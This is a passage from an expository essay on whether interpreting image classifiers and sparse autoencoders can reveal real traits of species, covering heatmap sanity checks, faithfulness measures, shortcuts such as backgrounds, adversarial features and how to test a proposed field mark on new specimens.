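Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan used altered images to study judges in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024). In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant awaits trial in jail. A network given only the defendant's mugshot accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions. Race, other demographic facts and the facial features that psychologists had already studied explained only part of the network's predictive power.

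To find out what else mattered, Ludwig and Mullainathan generated pairs of artificial faces for which the network predicted different chances of jail, and asked people to describe how the faces differed. This resembles DIFFusion's edits of butterflies, except that the network's prediction guided the change. The descriptions suggested that it mattered how well groomed the person looked and how heavy or full the face was. Other people then rated real mugshots for these features, and their ratings helped to predict the judges' decisions. Judges were less likely to jail people who looked well groomed or had a fuller face.

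The ratings of real mugshots matter because an image generator can add changes of its own. Once people have rated real faces, anyone can test the hypothesis without the generator or the network. Ludwig and Mullainathan also found that neither laypeople nor experts already knew of these features. The finding is about judges, though, and doesn't show which defendants are dangerous. It is also a correlation, so judges may be responding to something that goes together with grooming, such as money or a stable home.

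### Proteins and genomes

Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to networks trained on biological sequences, and many of the results so far are rediscoveries. *From Observation to Insight* reports that autoencoders applied to models of proteins recover well-established concepts such as binding sites, where other molecules attach. Networks trained on gene activity in single cells have been less informative, because their internal patterns mostly reflected which genes tend to be active together and did not reveal which genes control which. Other networks predicted the paths of planets accurately without having learned Newton's mechanics, so explaining those networks could not have revealed it.

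Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives a more hopeful example, from a model of genomes called Evo 2. Goodfire, a company that develops methods for looking inside networks, could work out a species' place on the tree of life from the model's activations. Biologists already had the tree, so they could check the answer, as entomologists could with the viceroy's black line. Goodfire expects extracting insights from such models to become one of the main ways of doing science. The tree of life result is a reason to trust the method, but it didn't give biologists a new insight.

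### What the successes share

In the chess, cancer, retina and mugshot studies, the networks learned from something other than an expert's judgement of the pattern in question. AlphaZero learned from the results of games, the cancer network from deaths, and the retina network from patients' recorded sex. The mugshot network learned from judges' decisions, but the judges may not have known what influenced those decisions. The labels on bird photographs are rarely independent of expert judgement in this way.

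In the three studies that used images, people also went beyond the explanation by turning it into a description of something visible and then testing that description on real images. Spagnuolo and colleagues did the first of these when they noticed the coffee family's leaf margins, but they did not measure the margins on new leaves. Their finding is about as well tested as Delavari's 14 guesses were before the second set of photographs.

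Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, argue that a genuine discovery has two requirements. Scientists must understand enough of the model to check the result, and they must be able to relate the result to existing knowledge, or they cannot tell that it is a discovery. The feature of tumour cells next to fat now meets both requirements, largely because pathologists could compare it with one of their own. The chess concepts do not meet the second, because nobody can say exactly what they are. DIFFusion's black-hole study does not meet it either, because it tested novices and did not establish what specialists already knew.

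Several of the bird and butterfly experiments were better controlled than the chess study, which had no human control group. They compared an explanation with random highlights, ordinary pictures or a rival method.

Taxonomists can get similarly independent labels from DNA, but these labels are not enough by themselves. The networks still failed on *Radomaniola* snails from new springs.

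## When is an explanation true of the animals and not only of the model?

When the networks misidentified *Radomaniola* snails from new springs, their heatmaps still highlighted the shells. Either the heatmaps highlighted places the networks didn't use, or the networks did use the shells but had learned details specific to a spring rather than a species. A taxonomist who wants to learn from a classifier has to rule out both faults. She can test whether an explanation is faithful to the model with only the model and some photographs, but she needs evidence from outside the model to test whether it is right about the animals.

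### Heatmaps of untrained networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple test of heatmaps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting with the layer that produces the scores, and recomputed the heatmap at each stage. Random weights contain nothing about birds, so a heatmap that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal.

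One of their test pictures shows a junco, a small North American sparrow. Grad-CAM's map changed as the network's weights became random, and so did a map of plain gradients, which measure how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score. Guided Backprop computes similar gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its map hardly changed. The map from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop maps together to get a sharper picture, hardly changed either. These last two maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without any training. A beginner might take the junco's crisply outlined bill and eye for field marks, although an untrained network produces almost the same picture.

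Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the picture fades in from a blank one. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several of the model's layers, the map this method produced still showed the bird's shape, but its positive and negative values were scrambled and their correlation with the original map fell to about zero. People cannot reliably spot this kind of failure by looking.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures, so its heatmaps cannot show how the classes differ. Grad-CAM's heatmaps became more fragmented, while Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

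*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result depends on the task. When the pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop highlighted that object, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. In a photograph of a single bird, the outlines and the evidence may lie in the same places. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful, though the failure is a reason for caution. Passing also proves little, because a method that produced different nonsense for every network would pass.

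### Removing the highlighted regions

A more direct test is to erase the regions that a heatmap ranks highest and see whether the model's answer changes. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026), which presents a classifier for tree bark from Bangladesh, reports this for 200 photographs. The test erases each photograph bit by bit, starting with the highest-ranked parts, and averages the probability of the correct species along the way. If the heatmap is faithful, the probability should fall quickly and the average should be low. The average was 0.298 with Grad-CAM and 0.342 with a random order. The reverse test adds the parts to an empty picture, so a higher average is better. It gave 0.476 with Grad-CAM and 0.354 with a random order. The heatmaps therefore contain some information about the classifier, but not much, perhaps because the evidence in bark is spread over the whole trunk. A variant called Grad-CAM++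 produced sharper heatmaps but did worse on every measure.

These tests also have faults. A photograph with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in the training set, so the probability may fall because the picture is strange and not because a field mark is gone. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that the result also depends on what fills the hole and how large the erased pieces are. One remedy is to erase the highlighted regions from all the training photographs and train a new network on the altered photographs. Several heatmap methods did hardly better than random rankings on this test. But if a bird has two good field marks, the new network can switch to the one that remains, so a faithful map of the old network would score badly.

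Measures of faithfulness can even rank the same two explanations in opposite order, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove for three of them. Two are easy to compare:

sufficiency = p(whole picture) − p(highlighted region only)

comprehensiveness = p(whole picture) − p(picture without the highlighted region)

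Here *p* is the probability of the predicted species. A good explanation has low sufficiency, because the region alone nearly restores the answer, and high comprehensiveness, because the answer suffers without it. Suppose a network gives "common tern" a probability of 0.95, and one explanation highlights the bill while another highlights the wing. With invented values, the two measures disagree:

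| Region | Probability from region alone | Probability without region | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Wing | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The bill is the better cue by itself, but other parts of the bird make up for it when it is hidden. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" doesn't settle such choices, and that people should justify them by the explanation's purpose. A birdwatcher who wants one mark to look for has reason to prefer sufficiency, while someone auditing the network has reason to prefer comprehensiveness.

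Explanations are easier to test on birds whose distinguishing parts are known exactly. *FunnyBirds* (2023) provides 50 invented, computer-drawn species, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. A program can leave out any part without damaging the rest of the picture, and measure how much the classifier relied on it. But the cartoon parts are large and distinct, so a method that does well on them could still miss a detail as small as the tip of a tern's bill.

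### Features that change from one training run to the next

Another problem is that sparse autoencoders start from random numbers, so training one again on the same model can produce a different dictionary of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in this starting point. They counted a feature as shared if the other autoencoder had one that pointed in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, or an angle of at most about 45 degrees). Only 42% of features were shared in a small language model, and 30% in a larger one. Many of the features that weren't shared were still easy to interpret.

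The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some carried information that the smaller autoencoder had missed, and others were combinations of simpler features. In their illustration, a small dictionary has separate entries for "blue" and "square", while a larger one has a single entry for "blue square", because the training penalty favours using one feature instead of two. A bird model might likewise yield "red" and "bill" at one size and "red bill" at another. Leask and colleagues doubt that any size gives the one correct list of features, and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

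A meaningful-looking feature is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of some autoencoders at or near random values throughout training. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on a standard measure of how interpretable their features are, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, three of four types of autoencoder found only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of features, found 43%.

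All these experiments used language models or artificial data, but researchers who study animals can use the obvious remedy, which is to train many autoencoders and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 on the same activations and calculated, for each feature in one of them,

reappearance rate = number of other runs with a matching feature / 95

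Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The stable features had most of the influence on the language model's predictions. The unstable ones were active less than half as often on average, so biologists have a reason not to discard them automatically: a rare feature could reflect a rare trait.

A better training method might also help. An ordinary autoencoder calculates its feature values in a single step, while the method in *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) searches for the best combination of dictionary entries for each input before updating the dictionary. In tests on two vision models and two language models, this made the dictionaries 17.6% more consistent across runs than the average of six existing methods. Such claims need checking, however. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) shows that an earlier method had seemed stable because all its runs started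 from the same dictionary.

Different training runs of an autoencoder can yield different features. For species identification, this makes it harder to find every visible difference, but it matters less for checking whether a particular difference is real. If only one run in ten yields a feature for a white patch on a butterfly's wing, someone can still measure the patch on specimens. But a biologist who trains one autoencoder and finds no such feature cannot conclude that the species lack a visible difference.

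### Faithful explanations of irrelevant regions

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can highlight something that does not differ between the species. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show this with what statisticians call suppressor variables, which improve a prediction without being informative themselves. Their simplest example can be adapted to birds. Suppose two species differ slightly in how pale their backs are, and all the photographs show them on the same kind of rock:

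brightness of back in photograph = paleness of species + light

brightness of rock in photograph = light

Suppose two bird species differ in how pale their backs are, and each bird is photographed next to a rock. Strong sunlight can make the darker species look paler than the other species on a cloudy day. The best classifier therefore subtracts the rock's brightness from the back's, which leaves only the paleness of the species. Because it gives the rock as much weight as the bird, a faithful heatmap would highlight the rock, and a counterfactual could change the classifier's answer by darkening only the rock. But the rock is equally bright, on average, in photographs of both species, so a birdwatcher can't use the rock alone to tell them apart.

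Haufe and colleagues find that many popular methods, including integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations, highlight suppressors. They conclude that faithfulness is not enough for scientific discovery, and that a method used for discovery should give importance only to features associated with the thing predicted. People can check a candidate field mark for this association without a new method, by measuring whether the mark alone differs between the species.

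### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label without being a trait of the animal. Training doesn't distinguish it from a real trait, because using either one raises the probability of the correct class. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) built a shortcut into the Waterbirds benchmark by cutting birds out of the Caltech-UCSD photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. The classifier has to separate waterbirds, such as gulls, terns and grebes, from landbirds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of the waterbirds in the training pictures are on an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds are in a forest, while in the test pictures each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

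A program that looked only at the background would be right for 95% of the training pictures and 50% of the test pictures, because it would misclassify every bird on a mismatched background, such as a tern in a bamboo forest. According to *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), a network trained in the ordinary way gets 60% of the mismatched birds right, so it uses the bird as well as the background. Accuracy on these birds rises to 83% with a method that uses labels showing which training pictures are mismatched and concentrates on whichever group the network does worst on. But people can supply these labels only for a shortcut they have already noticed.

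Camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, produce the same problem without anyone introducing it deliberately. Each camera stays in one place, so its background barely changes. If most of the bobcats walked past one camera, a network could learn to recognise the log in front of that camera instead of the bobcats. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) collected pictures from twenty camera traps in the American Southwest. The classifiers they tested did poorly at locations missing from the training set.

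Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes falls "catastrophically" in a new region. They give two causes, unfamiliar backgrounds and species that were not in the training set. Only a drop caused by unfamiliar backgrounds is evidence of a shortcut. The problem is still current. *WildIng* (2026) uses the Southwestern pictures and others from the Serengeti to test whether a model trained in one region works in another.

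A single heatmap that highlights a log instead of the animal could be an accident. Bent and colleagues recommend calculating what share of the highlighted area falls outside the animal across a whole collection of images, and comparing that share between cameras, seasons and habitats. They also suggest replacing the background and recording how often the classifier's answer changes. This last test is the most convincing because it shows how the classifier behaves, and its result doesn't depend on the quality of a heatmap.

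### Wrong labels, photographers and museums

The effect of labelling mistakes on a classifier depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose people mislabel one Arctic tern in ten at random. The correct name is still by far the most common among birds that look like Arctic terns, so a network trained on many photographs will mostly learn the right distinction. People may even notice a few of these mistakes, like the mislabelled butterfly found among the examples of an autoencoder's feature.

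Consistent labelling mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose that 5% of Arctic terns in summer have a dark bill tip, and that the people who label the photographs call every tern with a dark tip a common tern. The bill tip will then separate the two species perfectly in the labelled collection. The network learns this rule, a faithful explanation shows it, and the rule holds on test photographs labelled by the same people. Everyone would conclude that the mark is more reliable than it is. Inspecting the network can't reveal the error, because the error is in the labels, but DNA from the birds could.

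If one person took most of the pictures of a rare species, always in evening light and from the left, the network can learn to recognise the species by the warm colour or the pose. Museum specimens fade with age, and collectors may have caught all the specimens of a species in one valley. A paler wing might then be a trait of the species, a trait of that valley's population or a result of ageing in storage. Takaya and colleagues filmed their salamanders on two days with two models of phone, which shows how easily such differences can coincide with the classes.

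Researchers have to test the network on photographs from a photographer, camera, site or museum that was left out of training entirely, and not just on photographs held back at random. If accuracy drops sharply each time one is left out, the network has probably learned about the collections and not only the animals.

### One model, one set of traits

Even without shortcuts, a network doesn't have to use every trait that separates two species. Besides having a black tip to its bill, the common tern has longer legs than the Arctic tern. Suppose that both differences hold in every training photograph, and give each the value 1 for a common tern and 0 for an Arctic tern. Three classifiers could then use these scores:

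A: score = bill tip

B: score = leg length

C: score = ½ bill tip + ½ leg length

All three classifiers give the same answer for every training photograph, so their accuracy on those photographs can't distinguish them, but faithful explanations would highlight the bill for A, the legs for B and both for C. These differences matter only when the two traits no longer occur together. In winter, for example, both species have dark bills, so A fails while B still works.

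A trait found in one model is a cue that was sufficient for the training data. Kim and colleagues' two bark networks suggest that there may be several other such cues. If a trait is missing from an explanation, as the willow family's teeth mostly were, that isn't evidence that the trait fails to distinguish the group.

Anyone searching for traits should train several networks of different types, from different starting points, and compare which traits they use. Another way to find traits is to erase the one the first network used from all the photographs, retrain, and see what the new network uses instead. When species have several good traits, the new network can switch to another one, which makes this procedure confusing as a test of faithfulness but useful for finding traits.

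### Accurate predictions without the right concepts

A model can also predict well without containing the idea that a scientist hopes to find in it. Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed this in 2025 with networks that accurately predicted the orbits of planets. When they adapted the networks to related tasks, such as working out the forces on the planets, the results did not follow Newton's law of gravity. A planet follows almost the same ellipse on every orbit, so a network can predict its path without representing any force, much as Kepler described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them.

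*From Observation to Insight* uses this and similar cases to make a general objection. It starts from the view that scientists look for mechanisms, meaning reusable accounts of what produces the observations. Training rewards correct predictions however the network reaches them, so nothing pushes it to organise its knowledge around mechanisms. Interpretability begins only after training and can't extract what the network never learned. The paper proposes building mechanisms into the model from the start.

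In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, is a greater obstacle to understanding the world with the model than its opacity is. Doctors have plenty of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can add to their understanding even if nobody can follow its calculations. A network that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces has no such evidence to support it.

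Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that this holds only for a weak kind of understanding. They argue that people need to understand a network better than they do now to explain a phenomenon with it.

Species identification shows that both positions are partly right. Ornithologists have excellent evidence that bird species differ in plumage and shape, which supports a network that uses the plumage but not one that uses the rock under the bird. People have to know something about how the model works to tell which link needs evidence. But once an explanation shows that the network uses the bill, they can examine bills without understanding the rest of the network.

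### How much of the objection applies to species

The objection about missing mechanisms mostly does not apply to species identification. *From Observation to Insight* mentions a standard example from philosophy, the barometer, whose fall predicts a storm but does not explain it. A field mark is similar. A person can identify a viceroy butterfly by the black line on its hindwing whether or not anyone knows why the line evolved or which genes produce it. A classifier that has learned only reliable associations has therefore learned the right kind of thing for a field guide. The objection applies in full when someone asks why the viceroy has the line, because a network can learn to match photographs to species names without representing natural selection.

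Another part of the objection does apply to birds, because a pattern inside a model may not exist outside it. But biologists can check the labels with DNA and the trait by eye, without relying on the model. Similarly, Gambhir and colleagues treat machine-learned models in physics as differing from classical ones only in size. Scientists have to test both against the world.

These checks have limits. A DNA test can show that a snail belongs to the species on its label, but only tests on new specimens can show whether its shell shape is typical of that species elsewhere. People also can't check a trait by eye if it is too subtle to see, such as a faint pattern spread over the whole plumage. Researchers can measure how well the pattern predicts the DNA result, but they will still be describing it in the model's terms.

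### What people learn from a shortcut

An explanation that exposes a shortcut is still true of the photographs. Chiquier and colleagues' edits of squirreltail and Canada wild rye, for example, reflected where the two grasses grow. Birdwatchers routinely use habitat to identify species, because a small brown bird in a reedbed is more likely to be one species than another. But it would be a mistake to treat the reeds as a feature of the bird itself.

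Other shortcuts reveal only how people made the collection, such as which phone they used or which camera photographed the bobcats. This helps people improve the collection. For example, a curator who learns that a network recognises one museum's backing paper knows to crop the paper out and which species to photograph again elsewhere.

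## Can people perceive, name and check the trait they are shown?

A birdwatcher may look where a faithful heatmap marks and still not see the difference the classifier relies on, even if that difference is real. It could be too faint for human eyes, or it could consist of many slight tendencies that nobody can keep in mind at once. Some people also learn to recognise a species without ever being able to explain how.

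### Patterns that people cannot see

Adversarial examples are pictures with tiny changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many of these changes alter real patterns in the photographs that help predict the class but that people cannot see. Researchers had long treated adversarial examples as a fault in the networks.

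They define a feature as any number f(x) that a program can compute from a picture *x*. For two classes, let *y* be 1 for common terns and −1 for Arctic terns:

useful: the average of y · f(x) is above zero

robust: the average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) is above zero

Here δ is any change within a small limit. The darkness of the bill tip would be robust, because tiny pixel changes can't turn a red tip black. A faint texture across the plumage might be useful but not robust, because equally faint changes could reverse it.

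Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks can learn from such patterns alone. They altered each training picture very slightly until a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested them on ordinary ones. The networks were right 63.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and 87.9% of the time on a reduced version of ImageNet. Networks trained on the original pictures scored 95.3% and 96.6%.

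Traces of visible features could explain a little of this, so a stricter version of the test is more convincing. All pictures of a given class got the same wrong label, so all dogs were labeled cats, for example. A network that had learned what dogs look like would then call ordinary dogs cats, but the new networks still scored 43.7% and 64.4%. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on such patterns, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people.

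Later work disputes how real these patterns are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used them to train networks by methods that need no labels, such as removing noise from pictures. They report each result as a share of the accuracy the same method reaches with ordinary pictures. On small ImageNet pictures, the invisible patterns reached 0.645 with ordinary training on labels but only 0.141 with noise removal, while robust features reached 0.880 and 0.861. Li and colleagues conclude that the invisible patterns are more like shortcuts, which work for only one kind of training. This standard may be too strict for field marks, because a network could learn to remove noise from pictures of terns while largely ignoring a tiny black bill tip.

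Another explanation is that the problem comes from how networks store features. When a network stores more features than it has room for, they interfere with one another. Gorton and Lewis (2025) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that adversarial changes activate many interfering features at once. If this explanation is right, the changes may contain no information about the animals.

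*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to connect the two accounts with a very small artificial network. The data had 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and training against adversarial changes made the network drop exactly the weak ones. But the changes were several times larger than the highest value a weak feature could have, so the network could hardly have kept those features. None of these experiments involved similar species, and it remains unknown how much a bird classifier depends on patterns people cannot see.

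People may be slightly sensitive to such changes. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed 396 people pairs of nearly identical pictures. A program had altered one picture to make networks more likely to label it a cat, for example, and had added the mirror image of that alteration to the other. Asked which picture looked more like a cat, people favoured the one altered towards "cat" by about 6 percentage points. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that in earlier tests, where people chose a label for each picture, agreement with networks fell to near chance under careful controls. Even if the small bias is real, it wouldn't help anyone identify a bird species.

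Exaggeration can make a faint trait easier to see. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) changed the pixels of moth photographs to raise a network's score for the correct species. They had trained the network to resist adversarial changes, so it relied more on things people can see. With an ordinary classifier, the same method would mostly add noise. In one of the four moth species, the wing spots grew larger. Learners began with easy, strongly exaggerated pictures and gradually moved to harder ones with weaker exaggeration.

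Talbot and colleagues then tested the learners on unaltered photographs of moths, and did the same with skin lesions and tissue samples. The learners beat guessing by a margin 33% to 72% larger than that of a control group who had studied ordinary pictures. For example, guessing among four moths gives a score of 25%, so if the control group had scored 45%, a 50% larger margin would mean a score of 55%. The 33% to 72% improvement combines the effects of exaggerating the pictures and choosing their order.

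### Sums of many weak cues

Some classifiers don't depend on any single trait. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) presents a network that combines evidence from small patches of a picture, ignoring where the patches lie. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct class was among its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. The exact contribution of each patch is easy to calculate. Brendel and Bethge suspect that ordinary networks use a similar but more finely tuned strategy.

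Even a complete list of contributions may not give a birdwatcher a usable rule. If two species differ by *d* standard deviations in each of *n* independent cues that follow bell curves, the best rule that adds up all the cues is right with probability

Φ(d √n / 2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If *d* is 0.3, a single cue identifies 56% of birds correctly, three cues 60%, and a hundred cues 93%. A field guide that described three of the cues would be accurate, but its readers would do little better than guess.

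*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests two reasons why people may miss patterns that networks use. People's eyesight may not be sharp enough, or they may be unable to grasp a pattern that extends over the whole picture. Magnifying the picture could help with the first problem, but it wouldn't help with the second.

### Traits people can see but not describe

Chick sexers sort day-old chickens into males and females by looking at their rear ends. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) reports that experts sort 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy, looking at each for less than half a second. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that sexers say they often have no idea how they decide. One sexer, quoted in The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It’s Sexy Friday*, said of such a case, "There was nothing there but I knew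 it was a cockerel."

Biederman and Shiffrar also tested novices on 18 pictures. According to The Last Word on Nothing, the novices improved significantly after detailed instructions about what to look for. At least part of the difference could therefore be put into words, even though many experts couldn't do so. An explanation of a classifier might similarly identify a trait that birdwatchers already use without knowing it.

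Naturalists call the overall impression by which they recognise an animal its "jizz". It may come from one character or a combination of many, according to a definition quoted by Ellis (2011) in *Jizz and the Joy of Pattern Recognition*. According to a prominent theory in psychology, summarised in *Category learning difficulties in ADHD across modalities and multiple learning systems*, people have two systems for learning categories. One tests rules that people can put into words and relies heavily on working memory. The other learns gradually from feedback and is better for categories that no simple rule describes. If this is right, a sentence is the best way to teach the tern's black bill tip, while a difference made up of many cues calls for practice with labelled photographs.

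A person who learns a difference only by practice has gained new knowledge, and a test can confirm it. But that knowledge is hard to pass on, as with the grandmasters who learned an unnamed chess concept from AlphaZero. When the cues are measurable, taxonomists can instead publish the measurements and their weights as a formula, which others can apply with a ruler even if they can't see the difference.

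### Do better models have stranger concepts?

If classifiers become much better than people at identifying species, the traits they use may become harder to understand. Hubinger describes a conjecture of Olah's to this effect in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. On this view, very simple models are easy to interpret, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and use muddled ones instead. As models improve, their concepts become clearer, until about human level. Beyond that, Olah expects concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien".

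His evidence for the rising part of the curve is that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image network. Results from two of the species classifiers are evidence against it. EfficientNet's heatmaps for tree bark matched visible features less often than those of the older VGG-16, and the most accurate network for moth pupae sometimes highlighted the background. But these comparisons are small, and a heatmap may be confusing because of the heatmap method rather than the network. The alien part of the curve is speculation, and Olah told 80,000 Hours that where it begins is an empirical question.

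In the same interview, Olah discussed the mathematician Richard Hamming's remark that there may be thoughts people can't think, just as there are odours that dogs can smell and people can't. Olah's answer comes from a talk by the designer Bret Victor. People can't hear ultrasound, but they can see it by connecting a microphone to an oscilloscope. Microscopes and telescopes also make visible what people couldn't otherwise see, and Victor argues that people can build tools that do the same for unthinkable thoughts.

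Victor's answer works well for faint traits. Talbot and colleagues' exaggerated moths, for example, are an instrument that turns a slight difference in the wing spots into an obvious one. It works less well for a sum of a hundred cues, because a tool can display all of them but can't enable anyone to weigh them together at a glance. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested breaking alien ideas into digestible pieces, though he expected this to be laborious. A weighted sum is easy to break up, but each piece is very weak evidence of the species.

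Sceptics of microscope AI object that a useful network will always contain more than anyone can understand. *The limited upside of interpretability* makes a related argument by comparing advanced AI systems to ecosystems. Often the only way to find out what an ecosystem will do is to wait and see. Simplified models allow only limited predictions to be made reliably, such as roughly which species will make up a forest, but not which tree will fill a particular gap. One reader replied that limited predictions can still be the important ones. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win.

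The sceptics are probably right that no person will ever understand everything a good bird classifier uses. This is a serious problem for safety, because the part that people don't understand may be the dangerous part. It matters much less in a field guide, where a correct sentence about the tern's bill is still correct whatever else the classifier uses. However, the reader will probably identify fewer birds correctly than the classifier does.

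### New words for what models use

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as models surpass people. They propose that people coin new words for the concepts models use. A good word is specific enough to be informative but general enough to use in many situations.

A new word could also keep researchers from seeing what they expect to see. OpenAI researchers found an activation in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call the concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it may differ from what people mean by sentiment. The same caution would help when naming animal traits. HComP-Net's developers suggested that its pelican prototype captured the white crown, but a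 neutral name such as "head pattern 1" would leave the question open until someone tested it.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in existing words may be able to express any concept, but they point out that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. A single word like "house" is easy to join with another to make "houseboat". Birdwatchers already coin words for this reason, such as "supercilium" for the stripe above a bird's eye. But a word helps only people who can learn to recognise what it refers to, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it.

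All three later took part in a test of new words on language models. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small language model, and left the rest of the model unchanged. For each word, they adjusted only the list of numbers that represents it, until asking for an answer of that kind produced, for example, single-sentence answers. They measured success as

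share of gap closed = (score with word − usual score) / (score of training examples − usual score)

The average for seven concepts, including flattery and wrong answers, was 92%. Gemma was then asked what each word meant, and its description replaced the word in the request. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, but only 32% for the word for frequent use of "like".

Some of Gemma's synonyms made no sense to people, and Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. One was "lack", a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

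People already understood all seven concepts, and only models took the tests, so the experiment doesn't show that a new word can teach a person anything. When a language model describes a trait, people have to test the description themselves, because a description of a moth that lets another model sort photographs correctly may still be useless to an entomologist.

### How to check a proposed trait

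The white forewing patch that a sparse autoencoder picked out in the mimetic butterflies *notabilis* and *plesseni* is a good candidate for a full check, because biologists have not documented it well as a diagnostic trait. A check could go as follows:

1. Write the trait as a rule before examining any new specimens. An invented example is "if the white patch crosses a certain vein, the butterfly is *notabilis*". The rule should also specify the sexes and regions it covers.
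2. Have at least two people who don't know the species score the patch on new specimens, without seeing names or collection sites. Their agreement shows whether people can perceive the trait reliably. The pathologists who looked for tumour cells next to fat also worked without knowing how long the patients had lived.
3. Compare the scores with labels based on DNA, which don't depend on anyone's opinion about the wings.
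4. Teach the rule to one group of beginners, and give another group the same labelled photographs and the same amount of time but no rule. Then test both on new, unaltered photographs. Talbot and colleagues' moth study is a useful model. Its control group saw ordinary examples, and random Greek names replaced the species names in most of the experiments, so learners couldn't draw on what they already knew.
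5. Edit the patch and nothing else in a set of photographs, and see whether the classifier's answers change. Do the same with people who have learned the rule.

These tests may give conflicting results. If editing the patch doesn't affect the classifier, the classifier relies on something else, but taxonomists can still use the patch if it matches the DNA labels. If the classifier responds to the edit but the patch doesn't match the DNA labels on new specimens, people have learned about the classifier but not about the butterflies. A rule that matches the DNA labels may be new to science even if it doesn't help beginners more than plain photographs do.

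The number of specimens matters too. If the rule is right for all 30 new butterflies tested, its true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, since a rule with that error rate would get all 30 right about 4% of the time.

### Chance differences among thousands of features

New specimens are essential because a search through thousands of features can easily find some that separate a small sample by chance. The dictionary in the main autoencoder experiments had 16,384 features. Suppose they were all independent noise, and a biologist compared six specimens of one species with six of another.

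A feature separates the species perfectly if its six highest values all belong to the same species. There are 924 equally likely ways to distribute the six highest ranks among the 12 specimens, and two of them give a perfect separation, one for each species. The expected number of perfect features is therefore

16,384 × 2/924 ≈ 35

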